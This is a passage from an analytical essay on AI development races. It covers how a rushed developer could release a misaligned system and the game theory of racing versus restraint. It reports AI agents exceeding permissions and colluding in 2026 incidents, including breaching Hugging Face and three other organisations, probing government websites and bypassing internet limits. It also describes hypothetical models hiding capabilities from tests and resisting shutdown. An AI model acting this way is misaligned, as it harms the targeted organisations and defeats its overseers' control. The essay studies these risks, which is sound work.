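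Some of these other motives would remain if a developer had no rivals. From 2024 to 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. Each may have feared losing contracts to the others, but a monopolist would also find a defence ministry an attractive customer. Developers may also hurry because they believe their systems will soon cure diseases, or because they underestimate the danger.

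Developers could provide better evidence by recording how long they tested each model and which tests they left out. Outsiders could then see whether testing became shorter when a competitor was about to release something. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. This will make it easier to see when a company changes its rules, but not necessarily why.

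## How could the leading developer cause a catastrophe by accident?

Suppose a developer is a few weeks ahead of its nearest rival. To stay ahead, it shortens its tests and hands more of its research to AI systems. One of these systems is misaligned but passes the shortened tests. The developer lets the system help build the next model, which gives it access to code, chips and training data. The system uses that access to make itself hard to correct, and by the time people notice, they can no longer stop it.

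A catastrophe of this kind requires every one of these steps, so people could prevent it by stopping any one of them. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the later ones. Insiders told the Financial Times that OpenAI had shortened its tests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI, but no developer is known to have built a system that it couldn't switch off.

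### How much of the research AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase in May. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. A typical engineer now adds about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much these tools help them.

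OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Before June, the agents worked less in total than the people did. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

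People still choose what to work on and which results to believe. High-level planning makes up a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents write, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic tried to measure its models' research judgement directly. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive direction, showed the models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which was shown how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The models are therefore useful as a second opinion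 for a researcher who is stuck, but are far from able to direct a research programme.

Both companies produced these figures themselves and used AI to grade some of the work. Even so, the figures leave little doubt that developers have delegated much of the daily work of building AI. We can't tell from them how much of this is due to competition, since a developer without rivals would also want its engineers to get more done.

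### Why automation leaves less time to find a mistake

Suppose a model has a subtle fault that takes six months of use and study to discover. A developer that needs a year to build its next model will find the fault before that model is finished. But if AI has shortened the year to two months, the faulty model will have helped build three successors by the time the fault is discovered. It may have written some of their training code, produced some of their training examples and checked the results, so each of them could have inherited the fault or acquired a worse one.

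Anthropic says the misalignment that occurs rarely in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. Nobody has observed this compounding over several generations of frontier models. Anthropic considers it equally possible that models will be well enough aligned, and good enough at research, to find safety methods that people have missed.

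Anthropic reports that code review has become a bottleneck because people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. A developer in this position can slow the writing down or automate the checking, and a close race encourages it to automate. Anthropic now runs an automated reviewer on every proposed change to its codebase. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its claude.ai service. This helps, but if the same model, or versions of it, both writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same bug both times.

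People may also lose their understanding of the work. Researchers at OpenAI ask their colleagues for technical help less often than they used to, and one support team has stopped holding office hours. An Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Automation could reduce the risk of an accident if developers used it for safety research. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents looked for ways a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress as the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen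 the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Most safety questions have no such score, which makes them harder to delegate.

OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that can fully improve itself, and that it can't assume safety work will keep pace. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers of faster progress at the same time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The company had acknowledged another incident of misalignment the day before it announced its automated research intern, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

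### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems design and build their own successors without people. It is the modern version of Good's intelligence explosion, and it would shorten the time to find mistakes far more than any speedup the companies have measured.

One obstacle is that speeding up part of a process moves the delay elsewhere. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

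1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up about 3.6 times. Even if that 80 percent took no time at all, research would be only five times faster, because the remaining fifth would still take as long as it does now. Human judgement and computing power both limit the speedup in this way. An agent that designs an experiment in a minute may have to wait days for the chips to run it. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any other month since the company began counting, but its supply of chips had also grown, so agents can't be the only cause of the increase.

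A deeper problem, which the philosopher David Thorstad raises in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), is that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Rendall and colleagues consider this one of the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Suppose each improvement in AI makes research *r* times faster, but the next improvement requires *d* times as much research. If one improvement takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × *d*/*r* months, so progress speeds up only if *r* is greater than *d*.

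With *r* = 2 and *d* = 1.5, the following improvements take 9 months, then 6.75, then about 5, and their total never exceeds four years, however many there are. If *d* is 3 instead, they take 18 months, then 27, and progress slows down even though every model is better at research than the last. The companies' figures on code and working hours measure neither *r* nor *d*. Thorstad also argues that physical limits and bottlenecks would end rapid growth early, and the improvements in the example would certainly run into such limits before the intervals reached zero.

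Anthropic expects something in between, in which efficiency gains keep compounding while people set the direction. It thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off. But those measures mostly cover the work AI does best.

The accident described at the start of this section doesn't require an intelligence explosion. If development became five times faster and then got no faster, the interval between models would fall from a year to ten weeks, and the developer would build two more models before finding a fault that took six months to detect. Thorstad's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that a machine could far surpass humans within a few months than against the claim that a developer could build models faster than it can check them.

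### How a misaligned system could pass its tests

Even a good test lets some faulty systems through, and a rushed test is likely to let through more, so passing it is weaker evidence that a system is safe. In a hypothetical case where 10 out of 100 candidate models are misaligned and testing catches 8 of them, 2 of the 92 that pass are misaligned, or about 2 percent. If a shorter test catches only 5, then 5 of the 95 that pass are misaligned, or just over 5 percent.

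Repeated testing can also select for systems that conceal dangerous abilities. If developers keep discarding or retraining systems that show such abilities, those that remain may lack them or may merely not show them. Critch and Krueger point out that this concealment could arise without any intention to deceive, because the process favours any system that passes the tests.

They also describe how a developer could misjudge a system's power, since a system that is harmless when tested may become dangerous later. In their example, one group runs an AI system that manages machine-learning projects, and another publishes an algorithm that supplies the ability this system lacked. The system finds the algorithm and uses it. Both groups may have tested their own work properly without anyone testing the two together.

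Today's tests do catch faults, as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows, but it is getting harder to test the most capable systems. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks that take people at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Testing a system on work that lasts for days also takes longer, and developers want to spend less time on testing.

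It remains speculative that a system could hide a stable goal of its own through every test and then act on it. Models can often recognise a test, but that is much easier than keeping up a consistent deception for months while researchers study the model's behaviour and internal workings. A developer could make such deception harder still by giving each new model only limited access for a long trial period, but a close race discourages precautions like this.

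### Access and resistance

An AI system inside a frontier developer may be able to do harm using only the access it has been given. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster to find out why. Claude identified the cause in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken a person two or three days. Giving it that access was sensible, and most developers would probably have done the same. But a misaligned system with similar access could alter the training of its successor.

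An AI system might resist correction because almost any goal would give it a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't achieve the goal afterwards. This is the usual explanation, which Bostrom made well known, and it assumes that the system pursues goals fairly consistently, as a rational agent would. Current models do so only partly, and critics doubt that more capable ones necessarily will.

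Critch and Krueger try to do without the assumption that the system is superintelligent. They call a system unstoppable if no group of people could stop its effects, even if all the group's members agreed to. A system might become unstoppable because it can outdo human scientists and engineers, copy itself faster than people can respond, or persuade governments to hand over their resources. Critch and Krueger compare a system that copies itself this quickly to a virus, which can kill an animal without being more intelligent than it.

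Critch and Krueger expect an unstoppable AI system to cause human extinction unless someone has taken great care to prevent it. People need a narrow range of temperatures, clean water, food and breathable air, while machines can work under the ocean or on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would therefore be worse for people than for machines. The argument is weakest in assuming that the system is already unstoppable, since current systems depend on data centres that people power, repair and can disconnect. A developer can keep its systems stoppable by limiting what each may do without approval and by always keeping the ability to turn the computers off.

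### When agents reached outside systems

Several incidents in 2026 resembled the middle of this path:

- The breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training when it discovered its agents' part in it on 20 July.
- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests since April and that one model's malicious software had run on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and it later halted outside tests of this kind.
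- During the summer, OpenAI agents also probed US government websites, according to Associated Press, and the company later paused the training of its latest models.
- On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission, and the company stopped the training run, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

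METR investigated the July breach in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them.

The timing of the July breach may matter more than the number of agents, because the victim noticed the attack before the developer did. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. This is a poor sign for a plan that relies on the developer to spot trouble in its own systems.

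All of these accidents were recoverable. They affected a small number of organisations, and the developers still controlled the computers on which their agents ran, so they could stop the tests, close the gaps and start again. There is also no sign that the agents were trying to escape human control permanently. The incidents are good evidence that agents will cross boundaries their developers meant to enforce, but much weaker evidence that a system could stop people from restoring those boundaries.

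When a safeguard slows work on one model, a developer can shift computing power to others. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. The following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. The restriction protected against the model that worried OpenAI most but hardly reduced the total amount of training.

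### Why people might act too late

Developers might notice a problem and still fail to stop it. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines whose action is so "fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete. Critch and Krueger give a smaller example, the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, in which trading programs owned by competing firms interacted in ways nobody had planned.

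Even with time to react, a developer may hesitate to halt its best model, because warnings are usually ambiguous at first and it may lose its lead by stopping for a false alarm. If the model also runs much of the company's research and services, switching it off will disrupt those too. The developer can prepare by deciding in advance what would make it halt the model and practising how to work without it.

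Researchers who study dangerous industries disagree about how far such preparation can go. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are normal in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because small faults combine in ways nobody foresees. Others have studied organisations that ran hazardous systems for decades without a serious accident. Critch and Krueger cite both views without choosing between them. A frontier developer in a race would find it hard to imitate those successful organisations, because it replaces its most dangerous systems every few months and so can't build up decades of experience with any of them.

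### Would failures be gradual and repairable?

The most important objection to the whole path is that AI will fail as other technologies do, a little at a time and in ways that people can fix. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing an ability from using it in products, and from people and organisations adopting those products, which takes longer. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

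People would have many chances to notice a fault, because a system would have to work reliably in less important jobs before anyone trusted it with a power grid. A system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a disaster would presumably fail in those jobs first. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control a system that isn't perfectly aligned by monitoring it and restricting its permissions. They would rather make society better at absorbing failures than rely entirely on preventing them.

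Events in 2026 fit this view fairly well. The agents' failures were visible and limited, and developers responded with stricter controls. One expert in the Delphi study described below also expected that over the next five years, many narrow systems with smaller misalignments would cause real economic and social damage, without a single decisive failure.

But slow adoption protects people only from systems that can't do harm until someone adopts them. A developer can use a new model in its own research before any customer has it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face could do so without the company adopting them. The companies' own figures suggest that AI research is among the fastest fields to adopt AI. If a dangerous system appears there first, slow adoption by hospitals and power companies won't prevent the harm.

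Gradual failures can also be hard to reverse. Critch and Krueger imagine companies, run entirely by AI, that come to trade mainly with one another and gradually stop needing human workers or customers. People would lose influence over the economy without anyone having decided that they should, and there would be no obvious accident to investigate. People also have to notice a fault before they can repair it, and a system that hid its misalignment would, unlike most products, give no useful warning.

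Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a reason to think a sudden catastrophe through ordinary products is unlikely, at least while organisations remain cautious. It is less reassuring when a developer uses its most capable system to build the next one.

### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

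The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, both without new precautions and with practical, cost-effective measures by companies and governments. The table gives the average estimates for the risks most relevant to this section, with 95 percent confidence intervals where the main results include them.

| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
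|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| AI used for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

These percentages are high, but "catastrophe" here includes any event that causes more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or equally serious harm to something like democracy. A cyberattack that killed nobody would count if it cost more than $100 billion. Most such events would be recoverable, so the table doesn't give the chance of permanently losing control of AI. The percentages can't be added together because one disaster could fall under several headings.

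The intervals show how uncertain the average is, not how much individual experts disagree. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts gave very different probabilities of catastrophic outcomes. Misalignment and dangerous capabilities were among the risks with more disagreement, because no past record exists from which to estimate them. One expert argued that misaligned systems could well go undetected at the critical time and be able to sustain attacks on infrastructure by 2030. Another pointed out that developers have their own reasons to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and thought a little coordination could prevent the worst outcomes.

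The sample probably leans towards concern, because some of the experts had put themselves forward and each rated only the risks in their own field, where people tend to worry most. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but at least one used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million. Forecasters in that tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers that Critch and Krueger cite, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI able to do every job would have an extremely bad result, such as extinction.

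Estimates of the risk differ partly because a catastrophe would require several uncertain steps. Suppose there are four, and someone gives each an 80 percent chance once the previous one has happened. The chance of all four is then about 41 percent. Someone who gives each step 30 percent arrives at 0.8 percent, about fifty times less. The incidents of 2026 should raise most people's estimates for the step in which a system exceeds its permissions. They provide little evidence about the step in which people can no longer stop it, where differences between estimates matter most.

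## Would being first be worth the risk?

Someone can accept that a race makes an accident more likely and still want to win. If a rival will build superintelligence anyway, holding back leaves the most dangerous step to that rival, who may be less careful and may use the result against those who stayed out.

### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AGI to speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems follow about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Those systems would speed up the rest of science and technology and give the country that had them a decisive military advantage. If that country were China, he fears the result might be a lasting worldwide totalitarian regime.

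Aschenbrenner thinks aligning superhuman AI is difficult but probably possible, and that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead if the work needed more time. A country six months ahead could stop for three months to fix a misaligned system and still finish first, which a country one week ahead couldn't do. Likewise, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, the further ahead a leader is, the more precautions it can take and still win. Anthropic's current safety policy similarly requires the company to delay a dangerous model when the company is clearly in the lead. Aschenbrenner also thinks only a leading United States could realistically get other countries to accept limits on who builds such systems.

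*Against racing to AGI* gives two more arguments for speed, though it rejects their conclusion. First, safety researchers may need very capable models, partly because results from weaker ones may not carry over and because the models could do some of the research. In that case, slowing all AI development would also slow safety research. Second, if aligned AGI could cure diseases, people would die of them in every year of delay.

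*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* recounts that in 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and then share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. He has since called for slower development. Others still defend racing, and in starker terms. *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, claims that there is no second place and criticises Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, for saying it "does not matter" which country is first. Huang isn't neutral either, because Nvidia profits from selling chips to both countries.

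The argument for racing works only if being first brings a decisive advantage, the lead lasts long enough to use, and the more careful competitor wins.

### What a decisive advantage would require

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways superintelligence might give a country a decisive advantage. Superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's defences and command systems, or make the country's science and industry grow so fast that nobody else could keep up.

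The weapon would have to work against countries with nuclear missiles. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that the United States might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to lose even one major city to do so. A country that wanted to dominate a nuclear power would therefore have to stop almost every warhead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weaker side has 400 warheads. If a first strike planned by AI destroys 95 percent of them and missile defences stop 90 percent of the remaining 20, two still get through.

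The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI wouldn't end this mutual vulnerability. AI might help one side find the other's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a shield against missiles. But according to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon expects the other side to develop countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

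Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be real, as viruses were before modern medicine. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a fair reason not to rely on Fearon's conclusion, but it counts equally against relying on Aschenbrenner's, because a government that can't tell what superintelligence would do can't count on it to disarm an enemy safely.

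The industrial route would take longer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that a lead in AI would quickly become military dominance. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, which have to be manufactured. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so even a brilliant design might take a long time to go into production.

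The advantage of being first also depends on how far behind everyone else is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI improving through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. No single step need be decisive, so a country could reach AGI first and gain very little. This seems to be the most important weakness in the case for racing.

### How long would a lead last?

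Automated AI research could widen a lead. Suppose two developers are three months apart, and AI makes research five times faster once it reaches a certain level. The leader would make as much progress in the three months before its rival reaches that level as it used to make in 15 months. If each new model speeds up research further, the gap keeps growing.

The leader can still pause for only three months before it loses its lead. When the rival reaches the same level, it too works five times faster and needs three months to cover the same 15 months' worth of progress. The leader might make better use of the time, though, since its AI systems could do safety research during the pause. That would help a great deal if AI could speed up safety research as much as other research, but most safety questions don't have a score that an AI system can work towards.

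This calculation assumes that the rival has to make its advances independently, but copying is usually easier. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, argue that more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so improving on the best models is harder than catching up with them. A follower can also train its own model on a better model's answers, which it can get through the same paid access as any other customer. This technique is called distillation, and companies have already accused competitors of using it.

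Stealing a model would be faster still, because a thief who copied its weights, the values that training adjusts, would not have to train it. A widely used scale rates the security of AI developers from 1 to 5, where 5 means able to stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally place the companies at 2 or 3, and that reaching 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Brundage's chapter in the Perry World House volume lists several warning signs: hackers reportedly got into OpenAI in 2023, a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google in 2024, and Anthropic first claimed to be protected against sophisticated non-state attackers only in 2025.

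Aschenbrenner agrees that theft would ruin his plan, so he wants much stronger security. Katzke and Futerman think that better security would create another problem. If China can steal American research, it keeps pace and the lead disappears. If it can't, it may see no way to avoid defeat except to attack the project before it succeeds. China might not attack if it believed it could still win without stolen research, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

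OpenAI lost much of its lead between 2023 and 2025. Brundage writes that the competitive situation among AI companies regularly changes within weeks or months. A lead that short would leave little time for safety work. In Gan's model, giving every developer an extra year still left the chance of catastrophe close to one half. The model's numbers are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, a country hoping to solve alignment during a lead of a few months is expecting the problem to be fairly easy.

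One developer might still gain a much longer lead before anyone could copy it if better algorithms mattered more than additional chips and each model found better algorithms than the last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for this, and claim only that their arguments lower the probability of a decisive advantage, not that they rule it out.

### Would the careful competitor win?

Even a long lead helps only if whoever has it uses it for safety. Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would do so. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

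Every competitor can also believe it is the careful one. Brundage notes that several AI companies define themselves as safer or more transparent versions of their rivals. They can't all be right, but each can use the belief to justify moving faster. In Tan's model, fear of a catastrophe can lead competitors who hold this belief to race harder.

Racing may also change how much risk a competitor will accept. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), an essay by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that Rendall and colleagues quote, recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The essay warns that officials who think this way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. A government that entered the race because it cared about safety could, after years of treating second place as the worst possible outcome, take risks it would once have refused.

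Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain what careful development requires. At any time, a developer knows how to handle AI safely up to some level of capability. Safety research raises this limit, capability research makes the developer's systems more capable, and tests estimate how close those systems are to the limit. If the tests show that the next system would be too capable to handle, the developer has to be able to stop. Otherwise it will build the dangerous system despite the results. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests, so a race that makes stopping impossible also makes that research less useful.

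Speed also leaves researchers less time to study each model before the next one replaces it, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that, at every level of capability, a racing developer knows less about safety than a slower one.

A supporter of racing could reply that time for safety research is more useful later. A month of research with a nearly superhuman assistant might achieve more than a year with today's models, so a country should hurry now and stop just before the dangerous level. This reply weakens the argument about speed, but the plan requires the leader to recognise the dangerous level in time, and to stop when its rival is closest and success is near.

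Solving alignment also wouldn't remove every danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five, and takeover by misaligned AI is only one of them. Someone could still misuse an obedient system, a frightened rival could start a war, a series of smaller disruptions could bring society down, or people could gradually hand over power to AI. Laws, treaties and institutions would have to deal with much of this. Better AI might help people design them, but it can't make a parliament or two hostile governments agree in a week.

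Katzke and Futerman particularly worry that if a country won the race, the small group controlling its superintelligence, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over its own country as over foreign ones. This would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner hopes that the American constitutional system would restrain this power, but a race would encourage the government to build superintelligence quickly and in secret, leaving the public little chance to object.

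### Could racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman build their main argument on the assumptions of people who favour racing: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and know this. The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, since otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or interfere. But sudden progress leaves the least time to develop new methods of control, and a system able to defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of. So a country that stands to gain more from being first is also likely to build a more dangerous system.

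The same reasoning is a reply to people who expect an intelligence explosion to give the leader an unbeatable lead. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a person or government has a decisive advantage only if they still control the AI.

A state may still have reason to go ahead, as an example from Katzke and Futerman shows. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it. The United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, so it goes ahead because a 10 percent risk of losing control is better than a 20 percent risk of China winning.

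If China also had a 90 percent chance of keeping control, American restraint would cut the chance of losing control from 10 percent to 2 percent. Most of the world would probably prefer that. The United States would switch to restraint only if it considered a Chinese victory much less bad than a loss of control, or if it could reduce the chance of China building the system to below 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman think it could do the second, because China would face the same dangers.

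In their view, the two states are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but prefers to race if the other races. They illustrate it with these payoffs: 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, and 2 for a state that races alone while the other gets 0. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average. Racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better when:

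10*q* > 1 + *q*

This is true whenever *q* is above one ninth, so a state should keep an agreement even if it thinks its rival has only a 12 percent chance of doing so. That is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on the 10, which reflects their view that mutual restraint would be vastly better than a race. In the earlier two-government example, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, each government had to be at least two thirds certain that the other would hold back for restraint to be worthwhile. A government that expects superintelligence to be easy to control will use numbers closer to those, or will prefer to race whatever its rival does.

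Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by revising their initial prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual restraint was worth 3 to each state. They lower the value of both states racing from 2 to 1 because of the added dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because being first may not bring a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

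Strictly speaking, these changes aren't enough. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race. If racing while the rival held back were worth 2 instead of 3, holding back would be better whenever the rival was more likely than not to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have reasons to go that far, because their table leaves out the possibility that human extinction is much worse than a rival's victory, and they expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own.

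Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a state's choice affects what its rival does, which a table with fixed payoffs can't show. A state that holds back can try to deter or persuade its rival, while one that races may start the contest it feared. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises his essays for encouraging this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, which is the case that supporters of racing have in mind. They think no rival is that certain to race.

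### The rival's response in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the rival. A developer has a chance *w* of winning. Its own system would be safe with probability *s*, and its rival's with probability *v*. The developer values the outcomes as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, so a rival's safe success is worth 1 − *e* to it, where *e* is its enmity. The expected value of the race is:

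*w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *v* × (1 − *e*)

Let *e* be 0.4, so that losing to a safe rival is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The table compares four possibilities.

| | *w* | *s* | *v* | Expected value | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer races | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.598 | 33% |
| It holds back and the rival doesn't respond | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.576 | 28% |
| It holds back and the rival becomes safer | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.648 | 16% |
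| It races, then spends its lead on safety | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.738 | 19% |

If the rival doesn't respond, restraint makes a disaster less likely but leaves the developer worse off overall, because it will probably lose the race. Restraint becomes better than racing once the rival responds by raising its own safety slightly, from 0.6 to about 0.66.

Racing can also provoke the rival into taking less care. If the developer's haste lowered the rival's safety from 0.6 to 0.4, racing would be worth 0.562, which is less than restraint would be worth if the rival ignored it.

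Aschenbrenner's plan is the last row. It combines a racer's speed with a careful developer's safety, and is worth more to the developer than any other row. But the developer can't know beforehand whether its lead will be long enough. If the lead is too short, the outcome is that of the first row, with a 33 percent chance of disaster. If the rival would respond to restraint, the plan is a better bet than restraint only when the lead has more than about a 36 percent chance of being long enough. If the rival wouldn't respond, the plan is better whatever that chance is.

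Real rivals' responses are hard to predict. Amodei's competitors quickly endorsed his call for slower development, but agreeing did not commit them to slowing down. In Gan's model, when one developer slowed down, its rivals did so only partly. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it expected that rivals would respond to a pause with even less restraint.

The better choice also depends on the developer's enmity. Below about 0.28, restraint is better even if the rival ignores it, because the developer doesn't mind losing enough to justify the extra danger. Above about 0.57, racing is better even if the rival would have responded to restraint by becoming safer.

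A government could therefore make restraint more attractive by making it less dangerous to come second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend something close to this for the United States. They want the country to concentrate on becoming more resilient and learning to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down, so that it could avoid disaster however AI develops. If such defences worked, they would reduce what a country loses when its rival succeeds, and they would also help against a rival that was certain to race.

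## What do the first atomic bomb and the missile gap show?

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb thought they were racing Nazi Germany, but Germany was not close to building one. Some of the physicists also feared for a time that the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. About fifteen years later, the United States hurried to catch up with a Soviet missile force that hardly existed. These two cases show how people in a race dealt with the possibility of an unrecoverable mistake, and what they did when they learned that their rival was far behind.

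### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at the University of California, Berkeley, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what its heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If that energy made nearby nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread around the world.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory that built the bomb, took the danger seriously enough to travel by train to see Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, write that they decided more experiments were needed to rule out the danger.

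Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, meanwhile worked through the problem on paper. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, and Bethe found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He said so in a 1991 interview that Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. At the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, he worried only that a part he had helped design might fail.

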